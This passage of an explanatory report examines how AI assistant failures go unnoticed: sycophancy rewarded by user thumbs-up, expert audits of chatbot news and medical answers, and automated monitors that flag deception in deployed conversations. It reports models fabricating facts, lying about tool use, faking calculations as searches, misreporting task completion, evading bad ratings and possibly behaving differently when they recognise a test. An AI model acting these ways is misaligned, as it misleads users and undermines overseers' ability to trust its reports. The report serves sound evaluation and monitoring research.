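Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy-style conversations. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying and learned subtler ways to avoid a bad rating, such as asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

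The team had instructed these simulated users to respond in particular ways, so the experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how many real people would give them. This limitation matters least for the booking task, because a sensible person who couldn't see the error message would also be pleased to hear that the booking had gone through.

### How users rated real conversations

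*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study led by Anthropic, examined real conversations with Claude. It measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to believe false things about the world, adopt the assistant's moral judgements in place of their own, or act against their own values. This is broader than sycophancy, but sycophantic agreement was the most common way conversations risked distorting users' beliefs, while outright fabrication was rare.

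The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk. More than 95% of the Opus ratings were within one level of human ratings, though this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

The most common severe risk, a distorted picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

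The team also analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher thumbs-up rate than conversations overall.

The team also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Thumbs-ups were well below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, but still above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. In the December sample, most users who had adopted such a belief expressed continued belief rather than regret.

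Part of this contrast arises because the classifiers often identified harmful actions and judgements by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret naturally give worse ratings. This doesn't explain the high ratings from people with false beliefs, which suggest that users can approve of an answer because they haven't discovered that it misled them.

The study can't show that the risky parts of the conversations caused the high ratings. A thumbs-up applied to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The pattern held across topics, though, so it doesn't simply reflect higher ratings for personal conversations than for technical ones.

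Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favoured disempowering replies, as users appeared to. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to choose among the answers. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the answers in general. The reward model didn't strongly favour disempowering replies, though the thumbs data might have suggested it would, but it didn't filter them out either.

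### When ratings become the reward

If a developer trains on user ratings, a failure that users like becomes more common, and the next model gets better ratings. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are flattering and the rest are frank. Users give a thumbs-up to 90% of the flattering answers they rate and 60% of the frank ones. If the developer trains the model to match only the approved answers, the ratio of flattering to frank answers grows by half in each round (90/60 = 1.5).

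| Rounds of training | Flattering answers | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 61.5% |
| 5 | 29% | 68.6% |
| 10 | 75% | 82.6% |

Like hidden failures, this one remains in the model because a fallible judge selects the model's behavior, but here users prefer the failure to a good answer. The thumbs-up rate rises by 21 points while the model becomes less honest, so a developer who relies on that rate has good reason to continue the training.

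For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users both as a reward in training and as one of the measures in the A/B test. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. The test therefore partly checked whether the training had worked as designed, and gave only weak evidence that the design was good.

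The loop can also change who gives the ratings. People who dislike flattery may leave, so a larger share of the ratings comes from people who enjoy it. User ratings also let a model adapt to individuals, which ratings from paid strangers usually don't. Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out that a model generally knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but it can learn a lot about a user from the conversation.

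In practice, other rewards and tests slow this process, and a large change can provoke a public reaction, as OpenAI's update did. If OpenAI had made the same change in ten small steps over a year, users would have had less reason to notice any of them.

### Asking for the rating later

One proposed remedy is to rely less on users' immediate reactions. OpenAI said in its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Three months later, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no results. It also said it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. This may not help much with sycophancy, because people may also come back to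 an assistant that flatters them.

The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues uses a language model to simulate what happens after the purchase instead of waiting for real consequences. The simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't improve the outcome by describing a product more attractively.

The team also scored how well each purchase served the buyer. Buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. Human shoppers averaged −0.16 with the assistant trained on immediate ratings, which is worse than buying nothing, and 0.43 with the assistant trained on later ratings.

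Some of the benefit carried over to tasks unrelated to shopping. On TrustLLM, a public benchmark, the average score for avoiding hallucination was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on later ones. Sycophancy improved much less, with scores of 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 in the same order, where lower is better.

Later ratings work best when the outcome is clear and the user learns about it. The woman with the café will find out about the rent, but a student who never looks up "Halvorsen and Pike" would still give the answer a thumbs-up a year later.

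## Estimating unnoticed failures by expert audit

The student may never look up "Halvorsen and Pike", but a librarian who reads the same conversation can find out in a few minutes that the reference is fake. In an expert audit, qualified people review a random sample of transcripts of real conversations with the released model and count the failures. The developer can then check how many of those failures the users pointed out.

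### Defining the failure

Reviewers need a written definition of failure before they start, because the definition can completely change the result. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest professional reviews of AI answers, is a good example. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and 271 journalists reviewed the 2,709 answers.

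The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. By this standard, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing issues were the most common (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

The published counts give these rates for two of the questions that the journalists answered:

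| Assistant | Significant issue with factual accuracy | Significant issue with sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19.9% | 23.6% |
| Copilot | 18.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemini | 13.9% | 71.6% |
| Perplexity | 16.3% | 14.8% |

Gemini was by far the worst assistant overall, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers. But it had the lowest rate of serious factual errors, although its small lead over Perplexity could be due to chance. A developer who used the overall figure to judge which assistant makes the most false statements would draw the wrong conclusion.

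The sourcing category also combines answers without any links, which anyone can notice, with answers whose links don't support their claims, which a reader discovers only by opening the links. In one answer, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as fact and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. A user who opened the link would see that the video didn't support the answer, but would have to know the programme to recognise the satire. An audit of unnoticed failures should count these less visible failures separately from missing links.

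The definition should also leave out the user's reaction. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reprints a set of definitions for reviewing chat logs, including the "confidence trap", in which the assistant states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. This describes a successful fabrication well, but a reviewer who counted only confidence traps couldn't measure how often users accept false statements, because the count would exclude the ones users challenged. It is better to record separately whether the answer is false and what the user did about it.

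### Choosing the conversations

The developer has to draw the sample from all conversations in a given period, including those that ended after one answer. If it instead picks conversations in which the user objected, as Tang and colleagues did with coding sessions, the audit will miss the failures that nobody noticed.

Prepared questions are easier to review than real conversations, and they don't raise the same privacy problems. The EBU and BBC based theirs on real search queries, but people may ask chatbots for different things. ChatEurope (2026), a European media project with a chatbot that answers only from news articles, received almost 89,700 messages in its first 16 months. Many users wanted advice about their own situation, which news articles can't provide. Auditors who used only general news questions would learn little about how the chatbot handled those requests.

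A purely random sample contains few conversations on any one subject. If medicine and law make up 5% of traffic, a sample of 1,200 will include only about 60 such conversations. The developer can solve this by stratifying the sample, dividing the traffic into groups by subject or risk and sampling each group separately. In this invented example, experts read 400 conversations from each of three groups.

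| Subject | Share of traffic | Failures in 400 conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and law | 5% | 48 | 12% |
| References and research | 15% | 32 | 8% |
| Everything else | 80% | 8 | 2% |

The experts found 88 failures in 1,200 conversations, or 7.3%, but this figure gives far too much weight to the two risky groups. The overall rate has to weight each group by its share of traffic:

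0.05 × 12% + 0.15 × 8% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.4%

With 400 conversations, the margin of error for medicine and law is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 8 if there were only 60. But the overall rate is slightly less precise, because the sample now has fewer conversations from the largest group.

Stratifying can't help with conversations the developer has no right to read. Some users refuse to share their data, and some businesses forbid it by contract. Suppose 30% of users share their conversations, and the failure rate is 3% among them and 6% among everyone else. The overall rate is then 5.1%, but reading more of the shared conversations will only make the developer more confident that it is 3%. WildChat's users had agreed to share their conversations, so someone with an embarrassing medical question had good reason to go elsewhere.

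Protecting privacy can also make failures harder to judge. If the developer removes a patient's age and other medicines from a transcript, a pharmacist may be unable to tell whether the suggested dose was safe.

### What the reviewers see

Experts can judge some failures only if they see more than the user saw. To check a model's claim that it used a tool, for instance, they need the log of tool calls, including the inputs. Potts and Sudhof (2026) report in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* that thoroughly reviewing one chat transcript can take extensive research and is often feasible only with help from an AI. But a reviewer who relies on an AI may miss the same errors the AI does.

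The reviewers must also judge the saved answer, because asking the question again may produce a different one, and a correct second answer would hide the original error. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a 2026 audit in which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. According to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, several models correctly said on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, but said 2022 on others.

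The right answer can also change over time, so the EBU and BBC told their journalists to judge each answer by the facts on the day it was given. DeepSeek, for example, still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. The EBU and BBC also hid from the journalists which assistant had written each answer. In an audit of real conversations, reviewers should judge each answer before they see the user's next message, because reading "that can't be right" would lead them to look for a mistake there.

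Two experts should then review each conversation independently. If each misses 20% of failures and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. In practice they miss more, because some failures are hard for anyone to spot. When they disagree, a third expert can decide, or the two can discuss the case. The developer should keep the original verdicts to track how often the experts disagreed, because frequent disagreement usually means the definition of a failure is unclear.

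Few audits do all this. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), only one physician judged each of the 888 chatbot answers. A compromise that takes less work is to have only some of the answers judged twice. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), clinicians scored a random sample of 1,500 conversations, and different clinicians rescored 300 of them. The rescoring added a fifth to the work and showed how much clinicians agree.

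The EBU and BBC project teams checked that the evidence supported every significant issue a journalist had reported, but they don't describe having any answers rated twice. Their check removes false alarms, but it doesn't find significant issues in answers where the journalists reported none. If one in 20 of those answers had a significant issue, the true rate would be about 48% instead of 45%. Reviewing a random sample of those answers again would have given an estimate of how many the journalists missed.

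Even specialists miss many errors. *MEDEC* (2024) tested two doctors and several language models on clinical notes, some of which contained errors such as a wrong diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI's o1-preview found a larger share of every type of error than either doctor. But it ranked fourth among the models in overall accuracy, so it must have raised more false alarms than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model. The doctors' results are a reason to let a model suggest extra cases for experts to check, but not to let it decide those cases.

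### How precise the rate is

Suppose the experts find 40 failures in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, so the estimated rate p is 4%. The usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 4% ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) = 4% ± 1.2 points

The true rate is therefore probably between 2.8% and 5.2%. If the developer repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many conversations. The interval accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled, not for failures that the experts missed or users who didn't share their data.

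The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent. For the EBU and BBC's 45%, it gives an interval of 43.1% to 46.9%, which is too narrow because the 2,709 answers concerned only 30 questions, and answers to the same question tend to fail together. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

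A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question (about 90 here) and ρ measures how alike those answers are. If ρ were 0.05, an assumed value, the 2,709 answers would be equivalent to only about 500 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 41% to 49%. The organisers also favoured questions on which most of the broadcasters had published something, whereas the correction assumes that the 30 questions were chosen at random. Full Fact's repeated questions are good evidence of whether a chatbot is consistent, but they have the same weakness to a greater degree because there are only 22 of them.

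If the experts find no failures at all, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is absurd. The developer can instead ask how high the failure rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of finding none:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If experts audit 300 conversations and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. After 1,000 such conversations, it is 0.3%. For a product with 100 million conversations a day, a 0.3% rate would still mean 300,000 failures a day.

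Very small samples allow almost any conclusion. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an AI auditor that marked 279 of the 1,047 reference answers in a test of medical calculations as likely errors. Clinicians spot-checked seven of these verdicts and agreed with all seven. If the seven were a random choice, up to 35% of the auditor's verdicts could still be wrong. (The shortcut 3/n gives 43%, because it works poorly below about 30 cases.)

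### Comparing the experts' list with the users'

Once the experts have finished, the developer can look in the same conversations for thumbs-downs, corrections and reports. An expert has to check each one, because users sometimes object to correct answers. Suppose the experts found 300 failures, and users flagged 30 real ones, 24 of which the experts had also found. Users then flagged 8% of the failures the experts found.

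The users' list also shows how much the experts missed. The experts found 24 of the 30 failures that users flagged, or 80%. If they found 80% of all the other failures as well, their 300 must be 80% of the total:

estimated total = 300 × 30 / 24 = 375

The two lists contain 306 different failures, so about 69 are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish from one catch, put them back and see what share of a second catch has marks.

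The result is rough because the overlap is only 24. The experts' true success rate could reasonably be anywhere from 61% to 92%, which puts the total between about 325 and 490.

A larger problem is that the calculation assumes the two lists are independent, meaning that experts are no more likely to find a failure users flagged than any other. They usually are more likely to find it, because some failures are easier for everyone to notice. A garbled answer is obvious to anyone, while both the client and the reviewer can miss a subtly misdescribed court decision. In the next example, the lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, but the true total is 800.

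| Kind of failure | True number | Experts find | Users flag | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 200 | 180 | 26 | 23 |
| Hard to see | 600 | 120 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 800 | 300 | 30 | 24 |

The developer sees only the experts' and users' lists and again estimates 375 failures, less than half the true number. The experts found 90% of the easy failures but only 20% of the hard ones. Because the users' list consists almost entirely of easy failures, comparing the lists overstates the share of all failures that the experts found. The low estimate also makes it seem that users flagged 8% of all failures, when they flagged under 4%.

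It helps to estimate easy and hard failures separately. This gives 180 × 26 / 23 ≈ 203 easy failures and 120 × 4 / 1 = 480 hard ones, or about 683 in total. But the estimate for hard failures depends on the only one that both experts and users found. If the experts' 120 hard failures had included two of the users' four instead of one, the estimate would have been 240.

The estimate can also be too high if experts and users notice different things. Only the user may know that the hotel had to be open before her 6 a.m. train, and only a doctor may know that two medicines interact. If only 12 of the users' 30 failures were on the experts' list, the formula would give 750, even if the true total were much lower. So the developer should treat 306 as a firm minimum and 375 as a guess that is probably too low for failures that are hard to see.

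All of these figures count only the failures that users flagged, and users notice more failures than they flag. Someone who spots an invented reference and closes the window leaves the same record as someone who believes it. To tell these users apart, the developer would have to ask a random sample of users what they thought of the answer, preferably without suggesting it was wrong.

### What published audits leave out

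No published audit appears to have combined a random sample of real conversations, expert reviewers and a measure of what users noticed. The main published audits compare as follows.

| Study | Who judged the answers | Real conversations? | Did it measure what users noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | 271 journalists | No, 30 set questions | No |
| Full Fact | Its own staff | No, 22 set questions | No |
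| *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* | Physicians | No, questions suggested by search engines | No |
| *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* | Clinicians and a language model | No, generated conversations | No |
| Tang and colleagues | A language model, with two experts checking a sample | Yes | Only objections, which it used to select the cases |
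| Potts and Sudhof | Language models | Yes | Only visible reactions |

Clinicians in particular have had little data from real conversations. In their study of 888 answers, the physicians note that patients may ask chatbots different questions from those they type into a search engine, and that the two can't be compared until a collection of real health conversations is available.

News audits have continued, but mostly with set questions. The BBC had reviewed the same four assistants before the joint study, and the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that earlier round to 37% in the BBC's part of the joint study. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so it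 had probably not finished another round by then.

Two smaller projects from the following year used other designs. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes 30 questions that the broadcaster NPR and the rating company NewsGuard based on false claims, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. These questions test a known weakness, so they can't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. In Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, the journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy asked seven chatbots for the day's main events in Québec every day for a month. Only 311 of their 839 links led to an article. Roy was both the user and the expert, and he clicked every link, which few readers do.

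Surveys of users' awareness of AI errors don't check the AI's answers. In YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, 17% said they had never noticed AI being wrong or making things up. Among people who use it for facts every day, 11% said the same, and 33% said they came across such errors very or fairly often. Daily users see more answers, so they would notice more errors even if they were no better at spotting them. Dividing YouGov's figures by the EBU and BBC's error rate wouldn't give the share of errors that people notice, because the two studies cover different people, questions and answers.

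Potts and Sudhof come closest to comparing failures with users' reactions in the same conversations, although a language model labelled the conversations. Of 100,000 WildChat conversations, the model marked 62,557 as containing some kind of failure. Users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these and gave one in 12%. The other 9% were mixed.

The 79% measures failures without an overt sign, which users may still have noticed. In 63% of all the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so they had no later chance to object. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures had no overt sign. The most common type in the study was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves, and some of those users surely left because they saw that the answer was bad.

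The labelling may also have missed silent failures. The model judged each conversation from a list of signals that included user frustration and correction, so it could recognise a failure more easily if the user had complained. The same dependence makes the two-list estimate too low.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer 2,000 of the original one-message prompts. These models failed much less often, but the great majority of their failures again counted as invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user read the new answers. The experiment is evidence that models have improved, but not that users still overlook the remaining failures.

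### Rare failures and the cost of finding them

Expert audits are slow, and the models change in the meantime. The EBU and BBC collected answers in May and June 2025 and published the results in October, by which time the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. They called for methods that allow quicker and more frequent evaluation.

Audits take much longer when failures are rare. If an assistant falsely claims to have used a tool in one of every 10,000 conversations, experts would have to read about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If two experts each spent half an hour on every conversation, the audit would take 30,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work for one person.

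A simple search can narrow the task. Suppose the developer has 10 million conversations and finds 20,000 in which the assistant said it had searched the web but the log contains no search call. Experts read a random 500 of these and confirm 100 false claims. The other 400 may be ambiguous, for example because the assistant was referring to a search from an earlier session. Applying the 20% rate to all 20,000 gives an estimate of 4,000 false claims.

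The experts also have to read some of the remaining 9,980,000 conversations, since the search can't find every kind of false claim. It would miss every call made for show, such as the hotel sum sent to a browser, because the log for those conversations does contain a call. If the experts read 500 conversations and find no false claims, the upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6%, which would still allow almost 60,000 more conversations with false claims.

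## Automated monitoring of deployed conversations

A traffic monitor is an automated grader, usually a language model, that labels chosen failures in deployed conversations. Language models can read far more conversations than experts can. A monitor can also count a failure even if the user was delighted with the answer.

### How a traffic monitor works

The developer draws a random sample of conversations and removes names, account details and anything else that identifies the user. A grader then reads each conversation and follows written instructions to decide whether the reply contains a particular type of failure, such as the model claiming it ran a search when it didn't. Each type of failure has its own instructions. People then check some of the grader's verdicts.

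Williams and colleagues used this method at OpenAI to track 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking set to reason at length, labelled only the last reply in each conversation. For the dishonest behaviours, it also received the model's full chain of thought.

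If a model's reply includes "I checked the timetable", a grader with the log of tool calls can see whether the model ran a search, even without the correct ferry times. An invented reference, such as one to "Halvorsen and Pike", is harder to catch. The grader needs either web access to look for the source or a chain of thought that shows the model made it up.

The wording of a monitor's instructions largely determines what it counts. The grader in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how confidence and deception are related in language models, must consider ten innocent explanations before it flags a reply as deceptive. These include an ordinary error, obvious fiction, and a deception that the model considered but abandoned. The grader must also decide whether any problematic content came from the model, from its instructions or from somebody else. Without these steps, a grader might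 count every wrong answer as a lie, but they also cause it to pass over false answers that show no sign of intent, even though those answers mislead the user just as much.

### From flags to failures

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports that a monitor checked the chain of thought in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 thinking. GPT-5 thinking was less often deceptive than o3 in every category except one. It more often decided not to cite sources when its instructions required them, though in many of these cases there was nothing relevant to cite.

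Some flags are false alarms, and the monitor also misses some real cases. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. OpenAI estimated a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. The obvious correction is

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds the missed cases. This gives 4.8% × 0.81 / 0.84 ≈ 4.6% for o3 and about 2.0% for GPT-5 thinking.

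The correction is unreliable because precision depends on how common deception is in the conversations the monitor reads. OpenAI doesn't say what share of its internal set was deceptive. Suppose it was 50 of every 100 conversations. With a recall of 84%, the monitor would flag 42 of those 50. With a precision of 81%, it would flag about 52 conversations in total, so about 10 would be false alarms, or 20% of the 50 honest conversations.

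A monitor that flagged 20% of honest responses would flag roughly a fifth of real traffic, but this one flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5 thinking's responses. So either deceptive responses made up much less than half of the internal set, or the honest conversations in it were unusually hard to judge. The 81% precision figure may therefore be wrong for real traffic. If the monitor makes errors at the same rates on both models, the figure can't be right for both, because precision is lower for the model that deceives less often.

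A better correction uses f, the share of honest responses that the monitor wrongly flags:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (recall − f)

OpenAI hasn't published f for real traffic, so the table shows results for several assumed values. These results depend on the 84% recall being correct.

| Honest responses wrongly flagged | True rate for o3 | True rate for GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
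| 0.5% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

At 1%, the monitor's precision would be about 80% for o3 but 53% for GPT-5 thinking. The comparison between the models is more reliable than either model's deception rate. If the monitor works equally well on both, GPT-5 thinking deceives less than half as often as o3 in every row.

Experts can estimate the monitor's precision by reading a random sample of the flagged responses from real traffic and calculating the share they confirm, regardless of what the internal set contained. Estimating recall takes much more work. In the 1% row, only about one in 460 of GPT-5 thinking's unflagged responses would be deceptive, so the experts would have to read thousands to estimate how many the monitor missed.

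The 84% may also be too high. Somebody presumably had to recognise the deceptive conversations in the internal set to label them. Deception that nobody can recognise would be missing from the set, so failing to detect it wouldn't lower the measured recall.

### The failures in 1.3 million conversations

Williams and colleagues report more detailed figures from monitoring 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The table shows flags per 100,000 replies for the main kinds of dishonesty, along with the team's forecasts for GPT-5.4.

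| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misrepresented completion of a task | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Claimed real-world experiences | 49 | 15 | 35 |
| Claimed to be working in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |

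For GPT-5.4, the first four categories were the most common of all 20. The grader flagged fabricated facts in about 320 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 110 per 100,000 for sexual content, the most common type of disallowed content.

"Fabricated facts" here covers only lies, meaning statements that the model's reasoning contradicts, so it leaves out inventions the model treated as real. In OpenAI's 2025 fact-checking exercise, 4.8% of answers from GPT-5 thinking contained a major false claim, about 15 times the rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.4. The newer model may make fewer mistakes, but the narrow definition probably explains much of the gap.

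Rates this low are sensitive to false alarms, and the published figures are not corrected for them. If a grader wrongly flagged one honest reply in 1,000, that alone would add about 100 flags per 100,000. For lying about tools, the grader raised 65 flags in total with GPT-5.2, so at most 65 were false alarms. If false alarms were no more common with GPT-5.4, at least 142 of its 207 flags were real.

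False tool claims therefore seem to have become much more common between the two models, although changes in how people used ChatGPT may also have contributed to the rise. Williams and colleagues found that a typical behaviour varied more over the weeks of a single model's release than from one model to the next, but the largest changes tended to occur between models, and a threefold rise is large. The GPT-5.4 sample covers only two weeks in March 2026, so it can't show whether the higher rate lasted.

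The team doesn't report how users responded to the flagged replies. At a rate of 207 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 replies would include about 1,400 flagged for lying about tools. That would be enough to compare with users' complaints, as in an expert audit.

A grader with fixed instructions can't count failures that nobody anticipated, so the team also ran an open-ended search for new kinds of misbehaviour. It found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations. By their calculation, this rules out any new kind that occurred in more than about three replies per 100,000. This assumes that the search detects every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is thin. In a retrospective test, the search found calculator hacking, in which the model does sums in its browser and presents them as a search, but that behaviour was fairly common.

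### The conversations left out

The sample included only the GPT-5 series' Thinking models, and only users who allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded:

- temporary chats and chats by OpenAI's employees;
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations;
- the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products;
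- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent;
- conversations with attached files.

These exclusions leave most coding work uncounted. A programmer might paste a function into an ordinary chat, but an agent that edits hundreds of lines in a shared project would normally run through Codex or the API. None of the 20 categories covers special-casing tests, either. If the assistant told the programmer that the library's sorting function was finished, the grader might have flagged a misrepresented completion, but only if the sample included that conversation.

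The exclusions probably also affect the measured rates of invented references. If a student uploads a draft and asks for more sources, the model may invent some, but the attached file keeps the conversation out of the sample. The rates could be higher or lower in the excluded conversations, and readers can't tell which from the published figures.

Other developers also monitor traffic, but Anthropic's study of disempowerment measured different harms, so its rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's. Tests suggest that rates could differ greatly between developers. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on 120 software tasks in both Chinese and English. On one type of task, the share of deceptive responses ranged from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 90.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the other, it ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.8 to 99.2% for Kimi K2.6, with GPT-5.5 at 44.2%. These were prepared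 tasks, so the percentages aren't estimates for ordinary use, but they are a good reason not to apply OpenAI's traffic rates to another company's model or to another kind of work.

### Forecasting failures from old conversations

A developer can use the same graders before releasing a model by replaying old conversations, as in the test from GPT-5.4's system card. Williams and colleagues took conversations with GPT-5.2, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. If a traveller had asked GPT-5.2 about Sunday ferries in January, for example, the team could see whether GPT-5.4 would falsely claim to have checked the timetable, without misleading any traveller.

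The replayed conversations are also hard to distinguish from real ones. This matters because a model may behave better when its reasoning identifies a test. The team used GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests.

Replay predicted 198 cases of lying about tools per 100,000, close to the actual figure of 207, even though the rate for GPT-5.2 had been only 65. Across three releases, the rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts.

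But the calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 21, with 1.7 cases predicted per 100,000 and 35 observed. Replay also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have been more accurate in both cases, which were among nine such categories out of 20. On the main statistical test, replay did no better overall than assuming no change. However, it had a smaller error than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

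To find out why the forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The largest errors remained, so the main cause was the replay set-up, not the use of conversations with an older model. If the set-up had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the problem came from the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software used in ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

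The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also not made entirely in advance. The team registered a first version before the release in March 2026 and a revised one in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. They later found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The mistake made their method look better, and the published results correct it.

Replaying coding work is harder, because an agent's next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. An unreleased model could also do damage if it acted on live systems. The team therefore had another language model simulate the results of tool calls in about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session,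 a copy of the code, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. Simulation could eventually fill some of the gap in coding, although OpenAI's employees are not typical programmers.

Replaying conversations usually misses very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

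### When the grader makes the same mistakes

GPT-5 Thinking graded replies from its own family of models. A grader trained on similar text with similar rewards might approve the same wrong answers, in which case it would have the weakness that the second premise attributes to users. Some of the evidence described earlier supports this objection. Gemini 3 Flash was worse at recognising a corrected answer when it couldn't have fixed the error itself, and Claude Opus 4 accepted Claude Opus 4.1's excuse about "backward compatibility".

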